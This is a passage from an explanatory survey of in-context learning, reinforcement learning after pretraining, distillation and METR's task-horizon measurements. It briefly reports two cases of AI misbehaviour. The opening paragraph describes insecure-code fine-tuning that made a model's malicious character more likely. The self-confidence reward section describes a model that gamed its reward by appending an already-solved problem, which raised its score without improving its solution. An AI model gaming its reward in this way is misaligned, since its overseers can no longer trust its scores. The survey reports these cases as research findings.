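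This transfer is surprisingly broad, since insecure code has less to do with opinions about humanity than Welsh sentences have to do with pictures generated from Welsh prompts. One plausible explanation is that GPT-4o could already imitate a malicious character, because its pretraining text contains many of them, and fine-tuning only needed to make that character more likely. Janus-Pro had no existing link between Welsh words and pictures to strengthen. If this explanation is right, the effects of fine-tuning can spread widely when it shifts a general tendency the model already has, while a new skill may not extend far beyond the kind of data used to teach it.

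## Learning a task from the prompt

A user can give a language model a new task without further training by describing the task or showing examples in the prompt, the text that the model continues. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's weights don't change, so anything it learns from the prompt exists only in the numbers it computes while processing it. Researchers disagree about whether models learn new tasks this way or only recognise tasks they learned in pretraining.

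### Zero-shot and few-shot use

Suppose a clothing shop wants to sort its reviews under two made-up labels. It could give a model this prompt:

```
The zip broke on the first day -> bar
Fits perfectly and feels warm -> foo
Two buttons were missing -> bar
My daughter wears it every day ->
```

The right continuation is "foo", the word that follows the favourable review in the prompt. This is few-shot use, because the prompt contains a few examples. In zero-shot use, the prompt contains only the new review and an instruction, such as "Is this review favourable or unfavourable?" Fine-tuning a model for the same job would typically take thousands of labelled reviews, but the model would keep the skill afterwards.

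With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 could sometimes rival fine-tuned models. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically gave it 10 to 100 examples. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, it answered 64.3% correctly with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with more. The last score was higher than those of the fine-tuned models of the time that also had to answer without looking anything up. The examples were other questions with their answers, so they were very unlikely to supply the missing facts and probably helped GPT-3 use knowledge it already had.

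### Instruction tuning

GPT-3 did much worse on some tasks, including reading comprehension, when its prompt contained only an instruction, without examples. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, suggested that bare instructions look too different from pretraining text. To address this, they used instruction tuning, which fine-tunes a model on many tasks phrased as instructions so that it learns to follow instructions in general. They fine-tuned a Google model with 137 billion weights on more than 60 datasets, with ten handwritten phrasings for each, and called the result FLAN.

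"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" sorted its datasets into twelve types of task and, to test FLAN fairly, held out a whole type at a time. The version tested on inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, had been trained on no inference datasets, and on no paraphrasing datasets either, because those are similar. Holding out a single dataset would have been a much weaker test, since a model trained on one collection of film reviews has already learned most of what it needs for another.

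FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and on ten of them it also beat few-shot GPT-3. These figures use the phrasing that worked best on separate data. Performance on held-out types of task generally rose as Wei and colleagues increased the number of types used in training from one to seven. Removing the instructions from the training data made performance substantially worse, so practice on many tasks does not explain the whole gain. Instruction tuning did little for tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, and it made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at held-out tasks.

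*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) tested the same idea with T0, an 11-billion-weight model with a different design. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on nine of eleven datasets from four held-out task types, though GPT-3 was about 16 times as large. Instruction tuning can therefore help models not much larger than those it harmed in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

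Both experiments held tasks out of instruction tuning but not out of pretraining. The T0 team suspected that tasks already present in the pretraining text, such as quiz questions listed with their answers, account for much of what models can do zero-shot. FLAN and T0 are therefore good evidence that learning to follow instructions carries over from one type of task to another, but weaker evidence that a model can do a type of task absent from all its training data. Instruction tuning has since become a routine part of post-training.

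### Copying earlier patterns

One way a model can learn from its prompt is to continue patterns in it. Language models contain many attention heads, components that copy information from earlier positions in a text to the current one. Each head compares the current position with the earlier ones, gives every position a weight, and copies most from those with the highest weights.

An induction head is an attention head that repeats a sequence from earlier in the prompt. Suppose a story mentions "Delia Marsh" and later reaches the word "Delia" again. When the model processed "Marsh", another head added a record of the preceding word to its representation. At the second "Delia", the induction head uses that record to locate "Marsh" and raises its score as the next word. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) notes that such heads can work on material unlike the training data because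 they rely on patterns in the prompt. The paper also argues that they contribute to in-context learning far beyond literal copying.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested the importance of these attention heads by switching them off. Without them, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights predicted artificial sequences no better than chance, and a model with 3 billion weights did much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

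Literal copying can't sort the shop's reviews, because the new review doesn't repeat an old one. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how three open models with 3 to 4 billion weights do tasks of this kind. In the middle layers, about twenty heads add the class of each example sentence, such as "unfavourable", to the representation of the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in the upper layers act like induction heads that match by meaning. They compare the class of the new sentence with the stored classes and copy the labels that match.

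Gao and Gao checked this by moving internal values between nearly identical prompts. In one model, they swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, then transferred to the original prompt only the values that upper-layer heads copy from the label positions. This produced 86% of the effect of swapping the labels themselves. Replacing an example sentence with another of the same class and length made almost no difference, which suggests that only the class matters. The account is detailed and well tested, but it covers only sorting sentences under two labels, a small part of what people ask of a model.

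### Fitting a function to the examples

Some tasks call for a rule that no single example states. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) studied this by training transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on prompts made of numbers. For each prompt, a program drew a random list *w* of 20 numbers. The examples were inputs *x*, also lists of 20 numbers, each with the output

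*y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₂₀*x*₂₀

The model had to predict the output for a new input. Memorising old answers was useless, because *w* changed with every prompt.

A smaller case shows how fitting a rule differs from copying. Suppose each list has two numbers, and the examples are (1, 0) → 3 and (0, 1) → −1. The only *w* that fits both is (3, −1), so the output for (2, 1) should be 5. A program that copied the output of the nearest example would answer 3. According to *AutoElicit* (2024), which reviews this line of work, researchers found that trained in-context learners closely match predictors fitted by gradient descent, the usual way of training a model.

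A transformer can therefore carry out something like a training procedure without changing its weights. But researchers trained these transformers specifically to fit functions from examples, so the results do not show that a language model learns the same ability from ordinary text.

### Inferring which task it is

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that models use the examples to work out which familiar task they face. A document usually keeps to one subject and style, so a model can predict it better by inferring what they are. A prompt full of examples resembles such a document, with the task as its hidden subject. In symbols, with θ standing for a possible task,

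*p*(answer | prompt) = Σ *p*(answer | prompt, θ) · *p*(θ | prompt), summed over all tasks θ

The second factor is high for tasks that were common in pretraining and that fit the examples well. Suppose a prompt labels favourable reviews "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive", the ordinary task was 1,000 times as common in pretraining as this reversed one, and each example is nine times as likely under the reversed task as under the ordinary one. After three examples, the odds favour the ordinary task by 1,000 to 729. After four, they favour the reversed task by about 6.6 to 1. On this account, an unusual task needs more examples, and a task that starts with zero probability can never become the more likely one.

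Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text with known hidden subjects. The networks learned from examples in the prompt and shared some behaviours of large language models, such as sensitivity to the order of the examples. Evidence that real language models use Bayesian inference is mixed. When a Bayesian predictor adds its own predicted data to the prompt, its forecast should stay the same on average, which is called the martingale property. *AutoElicit* cites 2024 work in which language models lacked this property. They may still roughly infer the task without following Bayes' rule exactly.

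### Recognising a task or learning one

Brown and colleagues defined in-context learning to cover both recognising a familiar task and learning a new one. The difference matters for general capability because, if models only recognise tasks, examples in a prompt can bring out what they learned in pretraining but cannot add to it.

Researchers have tried to distinguish recognising a task from learning it by changing the labels in the examples. If the labels are random, the examples show the kind of text and the possible answers, but not which answer goes with which text. A model that recognises the task can still answer correctly. Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that random labels lowered accuracy surprisingly little, which suggested that models were mostly recognising tasks.

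With flipped labels, every favourable review is marked "negative", so a model that does the ordinary task answers wrongly and only one that follows the reversed rule passes. Gao and Gao cite a 2023 finding that only large models could follow flipped labels, and *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also claims that small models cannot. But *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that all the models it tested, some with little more than a billion weights, learned flipped labels to some degree when the task was to understand a given text. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as success, since a model can improve with more examples and still get many answers wrong.

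Flipped labels are hard for models even when they can learn them. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), a model needed many more examples to flip its labels for financial news than to adopt a persona, as one would expect if flipped labels were rare in pretraining. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task in which the model decides whether a series of steps leads back to the start and must answer "No" when it does. Fine-tuning worked much better than examples in the prompt alone, which worked poorly.

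Models probably both recognize familiar tasks and learn tasks from the examples in the prompt. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes these two processes to different attention heads. Gao and Gao found a similar division when they used meaningful words as labels. The heads they had identified using made-up labels accounted for the part of the model's preference that followed the examples, but the part that followed the words' usual meaning came from elsewhere. In models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, the ability to follow flipped labels grew along with the influence of heads that counteract the usual meaning.

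What these models learn from the prompt is still narrow. They must learn there that "foo" means a favourable review, because nothing in pretraining could have taught them that link, but they can already distinguish favourable from unfavourable. Label experiments therefore test whether a model can connect familiar ideas in a new way, not whether it can form an idea that was missing from its training data. Most of the recent experiments also use small open models, so their results may underestimate what the largest models can do.

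### Predicting from tables

Tabular models, which predict missing entries in tables, allow a cleaner test because researchers can control everything in their pretraining data. A hospital might prompt such a model with a hundred patient records with known outcomes and one without. The model predicts the missing outcome from the labelled records, with no further training. TabPFN, one of the best known, learned to do this from millions of artificial tables. *Real-TabPFN* (2025) continued TabPFN's pretraining on real tables and got better results on 29 small datasets.

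Shaheen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Surprising Generalization Properties of Tabular Foundation Models*, found that pretraining can work with far less variety. They pretrained 88 models on a single real table each and tested every model on 107 other datasets. One model, trained only on images of handwritten digits laid out as a table with a column for each pixel, still predicted Californian house prices well. A model trained on a table about colleges came close to a random forest, a standard method fitted to the labelled rows of each new dataset. Tables that worked well for pretraining tended to do so across all the tests, and training on a table from the same field as the test gave no advantage.

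A single table can supply many tasks, because the training program can pick any column as the target and any selection of the others as inputs. A table with ten columns allows about 5,000 combinations, and one with twenty allows about 10 million. Shaheen and colleagues varied the number of tasks while keeping the rows and columns the same. They measured the chance that a model ranks a positive case above a negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Models trained on five tasks scored barely above 0.5, and those trained on tens of thousands did well. The number of rows mattered much less. A model trained on the college table with 70% of its rows removed was still almost as good as a random forest, but with 70% of the columns removed it was only as good as a simple linear model.

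Shaheen and colleagues think that the models learn a general procedure of finding rows in the prompt that resemble the new one and combining their labels. The models that predicted best on new tables were also best at finding an exact copy of a row in the prompt (correlation 0.89). This is weak evidence by itself, because a better model might do better at everything. They also restricted the models' attention to a simple measure of similarity between rows, which should have reduced performance if the models had relied on something more complicated. Performance stayed the same for a model trained on a large collection of tables, and improved for models trained on three poor tables.

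These results are hard to explain with the Bayesian account, because a table of digits contains no tasks about house prices. Shaheen and colleagues accept that models trained on more varied data may approximate Bayesian inference, and they acknowledge that they cannot rule out other mechanisms.

Going from handwritten digits to house prices is far transfer in subject matter, but the form of the task stays the same. Thorndike and Woodworth could have counted the procedure for comparing rows as an identical element. The result shows that a model can learn a broadly useful procedure from narrow data if the data contains enough different tasks. The result may not apply to language models, because tabular models train directly on predicting from labelled examples, while language models learn this as a by-product of predicting text.

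### Examples from another field

In *Reason Analogically via Cross-domain Prior Knowledge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether examples of one kind of reasoning help language models with another. They took each question from one set of problems, searched another set for the examples most similar in meaning, and put these in the prompt with their answers. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, relative to the same model without examples.

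| Examples | Questions | 4 billion weights | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deductive proofs | Logic puzzles | +0.3 | +5.3 | +12.3 |
| School mathematics | Logic puzzles | +0.3 | +2.0 | +8.3 |
| School mathematics | Deductive proofs | −6.2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Artificial deduction problems | School mathematics | −1.3 | −0.8 | +0.1 |

The examples helped the largest model most on logic puzzles, but the smallest model often did worse with them than without them. When the researchers chose example proofs that shared words with the question, the smallest model's accuracy on the puzzles fell by 19 points.

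Only the larger gains are convincing. A model's score without examples should be the same regardless of which examples are used in the other condition, but the smallest model's score without examples on logic puzzles varies between 56% and 63%, so differences of a few points could be noise. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to examples with a similar chain of reasoning, which help a model supply a step it would otherwise miss. To support this, they had another language model classify the reasoning in questions that Gemma got right only with examples. They did not compare these with questions where the examples failed to help, so the explanation is tentative. All six of their test sets involve logic or mathematics, so the transfer is between fairly similar tasks.

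### Keeping what the model has learned

When a conversation ends, a model loses what it learned from the prompt. A model that starts each day with an empty prompt therefore doesn't get better at a new job over a month, as a person would. Developers can keep the lessons by storing them as text for later prompts or training them into the weights.

Agents, which are systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools, now commonly store lessons. The software around the model, called the harness, can save a user's preferences, lessons from a failed attempt or instructions for a procedure that worked, and later add the relevant ones to the prompt. This leaves the model's existing abilities intact, but the method works only if the agent saves the right lesson, finds it again and applies it correctly.

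*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests how well agents build on earlier work. More than 50 professionals wrote 120 tasks, each with five assignments that an agent must pass in order. In one task, the agent first reviews which bug fixes affect a company's chip, then uses that list to explain a faulty counter, and later adapts the fixes to the chip's older design. The agents could keep notes throughout the exam, but their weights stayed fixed. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, passed 42.2% of the assignments with one attempt at each. With feedback and a second attempt, it passed 47.7%, and it completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks.

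These scores understate what the agents can do, because an agent that fails an assignment also fails all the later ones in that task. With second attempts, Claude Opus 5 passed 86% of the first assignments. It passed between 66% and 85% of the assignments it reached at each later stage, with no steady decline. The marking is also strict. An assignment has about 27 requirements on average, and an agent with a 97% chance of meeting each one would meet all 27 only 44% of the time.

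The exam does not measure how much the stored lessons helped. Measuring that would require a comparison with the same agents when their notes are erased before each task, which *Continual Learning Exam* recommends. The harness clearly matters, since the same six models, given a second attempt, passed an average of 28.2% of assignments in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Better memory may explain part of the difference, but the harnesses also differ in other ways.

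Further training would store lessons in the model's weights, but it can also make the model forget earlier skills, as when Janus-Pro lost its ability to use Welsh after training on anime pictures. Researchers have known about this problem since 1989. One remedy, replay, mixes old examples into the new training data. Others penalise changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, penalise departures from the old model's outputs, or freeze the old weights and add new ones for each task. Replay requires developers to keep suitable old data. Adding weights protects earlier skills, but the model grows with every task and needs a way to select which added weights to use.

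## Reinforcement learning after pretraining and how far its gains spread

Pretraining and most fine-tuning teach a model to imitate existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a training program adjusts the weights according to how well those answers score. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning heavily to build reasoning models, mostly on problems in mathematics and programming, where software can score the answers. Researchers still disagree about how much these models improve at other work, especially work that is hard to score.

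### Learning from checked answers

A verifiable reward is a score from an automatic check, such as whether a final answer matches the key or a program passes its tests. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a popular way to train on such rewards, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and each answer gets a reward *r* of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

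*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of all *r*) / (standard deviation of all *r*)

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer scores (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one scores (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The program raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers that of every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to these scores. A rule called clipping limits how much any token's probability can change in one round.

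Every token in an answer gets the same score. Faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer therefore gets the same score as a sound proof, and a good first step in a failed attempt is penalised along with the rest of it. Over many samples these errors partly cancel, because good steps lead to correct answers more often than bad ones.

If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts has a 15% chance of at least one success in eight, compared with 0.8% for a model that solves it in 0.1% of attempts. Training therefore works best on problems that the model already solves some of the time.

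*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a base model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained with GRPO without first showing it worked solutions. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest for American school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers became much longer, and it began to check its steps and try other approaches. Contests like this are now too easy to distinguish between the best systems, some of which have solved open mathematical problems.

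### Rewards without an answer key

Problems with checked answers take a lot of work to write, and many fields have few of them, so researchers have tried training models without known answers. In *TTRL* (2025), the model answers each question many times, and the training program treats the most common answer as correct. The 7-billion-weight model Qwen2.5-Math improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME after training this way on the AIME questions themselves, without their answers.

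Voting works when a model's mistakes are scattered. If 30% of its answers are right and the other 70% are spread over dozens of different errors, the right answer gets the most votes. But if 40% are the same wrong answer, training rewards that answer and makes it more common. Voting also works only when a program can tell whether two answers are the same, which rules out essays and research plans.

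Another option is to reward the model's own confidence. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), Zhao, Kang and colleagues gave higher rewards when the model concentrated its probability on few tokens. The results roughly matched those of training with an answer key on mathematics and were better on programming. But when a fixed copy of the original model measured the confidence, the trained model learned to exploit the reward by adding a second, already solved problem to its answers, which raised its score without improving its solution. *No Free Lunch* (2025) tested several rewards of this type and found that they helped base models early in training, but that performance fell below its starting level with more training.

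A model can also set its own problems. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a model writes short Python programs, then predicts a program's output, finds an input that produces a given output, or reconstructs a program from examples. Running the code checks each answer. The model gets a larger reward for setting problems that it often gets wrong, but no reward for problems that it never solves. Two 7-billion-weight models trained this way gained 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points on mathematics tests without practising any mathematics problems.

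That method uses a Python interpreter to check answers, so it works only on problems whose answers a machine can verify. *R-Zero* (2025) replaced the interpreter with a majority vote. As the model set harder problems, the share of voted answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds, so the training signal got worse just as the problems became hard enough for the model to learn from.

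### From mathematics to other fields

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, programming, planning and following instructions. Most models that had improved at mathematics had improved little elsewhere. Because the models differed in many ways, Huan and colleagues also trained two versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems. One version learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions, and the other learned through reinforcement, with rewards based on whether its final answers were correct. Both got better at mathematics. The reinforcement version also improved on other kinds of reasoning and kept its general abilities, while the imitation version lost some of them.

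Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, where SFT (supervised fine-tuning) means training by imitation. They used a card game where the model must combine four cards to make 24, and a task of following directions through city streets. After training, they changed one rule in each task. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings had all counted as 10 but now counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the street task, "left" and "right" replaced compass directions. The table gives success rates under the new rules, with accuracy per step for the street task.

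| Task under the changed rule | Starting model | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, cards shown in pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Street directions, described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Street directions, with pictures | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably means that the model kept answering in the old format, since it is unlikely to have forgotten how to follow a route. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) supports this reading, finding that imitation carried over to new rules much better when the training examples varied their instructions. The gains from reinforcement learning on the card game are also small, and changing a card's value tests only transfer to a very similar task.

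Reinforcement learning seems to preserve old abilities better than imitation does, and *RL's Razor* (2025) offers an explanation. Many sets of weights would solve a new task. Because reinforcement learning works from answers the model already produces, it tends to find a solution close to the original model. Imitation can pull the model towards text it would never have written, which does more damage to its other abilities.

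Where the gains spread may depend on pretraining. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled 92,000 checkable problems in six fields. Training in other fields easily improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, but performance on logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables improved mainly when the model trained on those tasks directly. Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining text, which contains a great deal of mathematics, code and science and much less of the other three. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that gains were large on tasks similar to the training problems but could vanish in fields that require different reasoning patterns.

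### Copying a teacher's way of reasoning

Developers often train a strong model with reinforcement learning and then transfer its abilities to another model, which is called distillation. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained (the student) generates its own answers, and the strong model (the teacher) is used to score every token. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, the token's score is ln(0.4/0.2), or +0.69, and training makes it more likely. If the teacher gave it 0.1, the score would be −0.69, and training would make it less likely.

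Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, used this method to study transfer between fields. They trained students with 1.5 or 7 billion weights and compared teachers built on the student's base model with teachers built on a different one. With a teacher from the same base, students trained only on mathematics prompts improved clearly at programming and came close to the teacher's level. Training on programming or science prompts also improved their mathematics. Students of teachers from a different base improved mainly in the field they trained on, even when the teacher was stronger.

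The choice of mathematics problems for training hardly mattered. In one teacher-student pairing, the student averaged 41.4% on six tests whether it trained on a random selection of problems, only on problems it had always solved, or only on problems it had never solved. Problems the teacher could not solve were as useful as those it always solved. The students must have learned something about how the teacher reasons, because they could not have been learning answers.

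This is some of the best evidence that training in one field can change how a model works in others. But the student acquires only what the teacher has, including its weaknesses. One teacher specialised in mathematics was worse at science than its student, and distillation lowered the student's science score whether the prompts were about science or mathematics. When Li and colleagues combined several specialist teachers, giving each the prompts in its own field, the student's abilities varied with the mixture because each teacher also influenced the other fields. Since broad transfer needed a shared base model, the teacher may be adjusting abilities that the student already had from pretraining.

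### New ability or better use of the old

Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable is the subject of a long dispute. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started much of it with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared trained models with their base models by pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

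1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of two problems. Training raises the first to 60% and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 2% to 30%. With 128 attempts, the base model has a 92% chance of solving each problem. The trained model will almost certainly solve the first and never the second, so its average success rate is about 50%. The trained model is far more useful but solves a smaller range of problems.

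Yue and colleagues found that, in several families of models, the trained models solved more problems than the base models when given one attempt, but fewer when given many. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. The base models were also already reasonably likely to produce the trained models' solutions. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, widened the range of problems a model could solve.

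A model given many attempts may also reach the right answer by luck. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand blind guesses would have a 63% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning in most cases. They also saw the same pattern in programming, where guessing rarely works. But *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was right and another model judged the reasoning correct. By that measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME problems at every number of attempts.

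Longer training may also change the result. For *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. The trained model solved some tasks that the original failed however many attempts it was given, including a planning puzzle absent from the training problems. Single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. The range of problems the model could solve grew most where the original had been weakest, and shrank on some mathematics tests. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) later concluded that models trained this way generally lose more correct solutions than they gain.

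Experiments on natural problems cannot fully settle the matter, because nobody knows everything a base model can do. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by inventing operations on strings of letters. They taught a model each operation separately, then used reinforcement learning on problems that applied one operation to the result of another. The model then solved problems that chained more operations than any it had trained on. Neither imitating correct solutions to the same problems nor reinforcement learning on single operations produced this ability. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic operations.

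Reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in ways it could not before, but only if the model already has those skills. That leaves a lot of room for progress, since most new mathematics also combines known steps. This is consistent with the argument of OpenAI's chief scientist that pretraining creates a model's abilities, if "abilities" means the component skills.

Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable can matter little in practice. A base model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts is useful only if something can pick out the correct answer. A checker may be able to do this in mathematics, but testing a thousand business plans is impractical. Training that raises the success rate to 60% makes the ability usable.

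### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with different rewards changed its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| Basis of the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |

Random rewards produced almost three-quarters of the full gain, even though they carry no information about mathematics. Similar rewards often produced no gain in Llama and OLMo models.

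Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the Qwen model's tendency to write Python code while reasoning, even though it could not run the code. Its answers were more accurate when they included code, and the share that did rose from 65% to over 90% after training with random rewards. Random rewards favour no particular answer on average, but clipping affects common and rare behaviour differently, and Shao and colleagues argue that this strengthened what the model already tended to do. Another possible explanation is contamination, the presence of test questions in the pretraining data.

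The result casts doubt on many experiments from 2025 that used Qwen models, including the AIME gain from majority voting. An improvement after training does not show that the reward taught the model anything unless researchers also try a meaningless reward or repeat the experiment on other model families. Real rewards are still useful, since they worked better even here, and a random reward could not have taught a model to chain Yuan and colleagues' invented operations.

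### Time horizons

Most of these experiments used short problems and small models. METR measures how long a task the leading systems can complete. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times people on each task, fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve relating the model's chance of success to that time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The best models' horizon was around 50 minutes in March 2025 and had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

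The tasks soon became too easy to measure the best models well. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. A month later METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that, according to METR's Joel Becker, adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to 8 hours or 20. Harder tasks are expensive to add, because timing one person on a 160-hour task costs $8,000 at METR's minimum pay of $50 an hour. Few good programmers can take a month away from their jobs to do one.

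METR published a new version on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The new collection includes much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended.

These horizons mostly describe work that software can score. Witkin, one of the measure's sharpest critics, argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace skilled workers. He draws on METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real ones. A program could score every task, which limited how open-ended they could be. No task involved other autonomous agents, few required careful use of a limited resource, and a single mistake rarely had severe consequences. His conclusion goes too far, since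 a rise in horizons from seconds to hours on difficult programming tasks is a real change in what the systems can do. But the tasks closely resemble the problems developers use for reinforcement learning, so progress on them could easily outpace progress elsewhere.

### Tasks that call for judgement

METR's November update tests this with tasks that require judgement. In one, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems and METR's researchers mark the design. In another, a model scores philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

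Newsroom America writes that METR's staff considered none of the evaluation designs useful, but it also quotes more favourable grades from METR. The designs were "clearly below the bar" a year ago, while those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". Judgement therefore lags behind programming, but it has improved. A few expert grades are not enough to estimate a doubling time for that improvement, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

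Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work. He thinks a fuller understanding will take much more research. That is reasonable, because the gap METR has shown between two kinds of task could come from what developers train on, how hard the tasks are or the graders' standards.

The same uncertainty affects METR's review of Anthropic, published earlier in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index behind this estimate measures tasks that are easy to check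 and may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot examine how METR reached its figures.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates how often coding agents complete the tasks that its researchers give them, without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rates vary widely by type of work:

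| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

The second and fourth of these figures come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives figures for broader categories from August to October, which are 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

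Success rates do not simply follow how easy the work is to check. Writing code for running models has the lowest rate, even though tests can show whether the code runs correctly and quickly. Agents do well at answering technical questions, where answers are harder to score automatically. Task size may explain much of this, since answering a question is usually a smaller job than changing a large software system. A fair comparison would need success rates for tasks of equal length, which the breakdown by type does not give.

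OpenAI also warns that the rise since March may partly reflect which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Researchers may have learned what agents are good at, which would inflate the figures, or started trusting agents with harder work, which would hide some of the progress.

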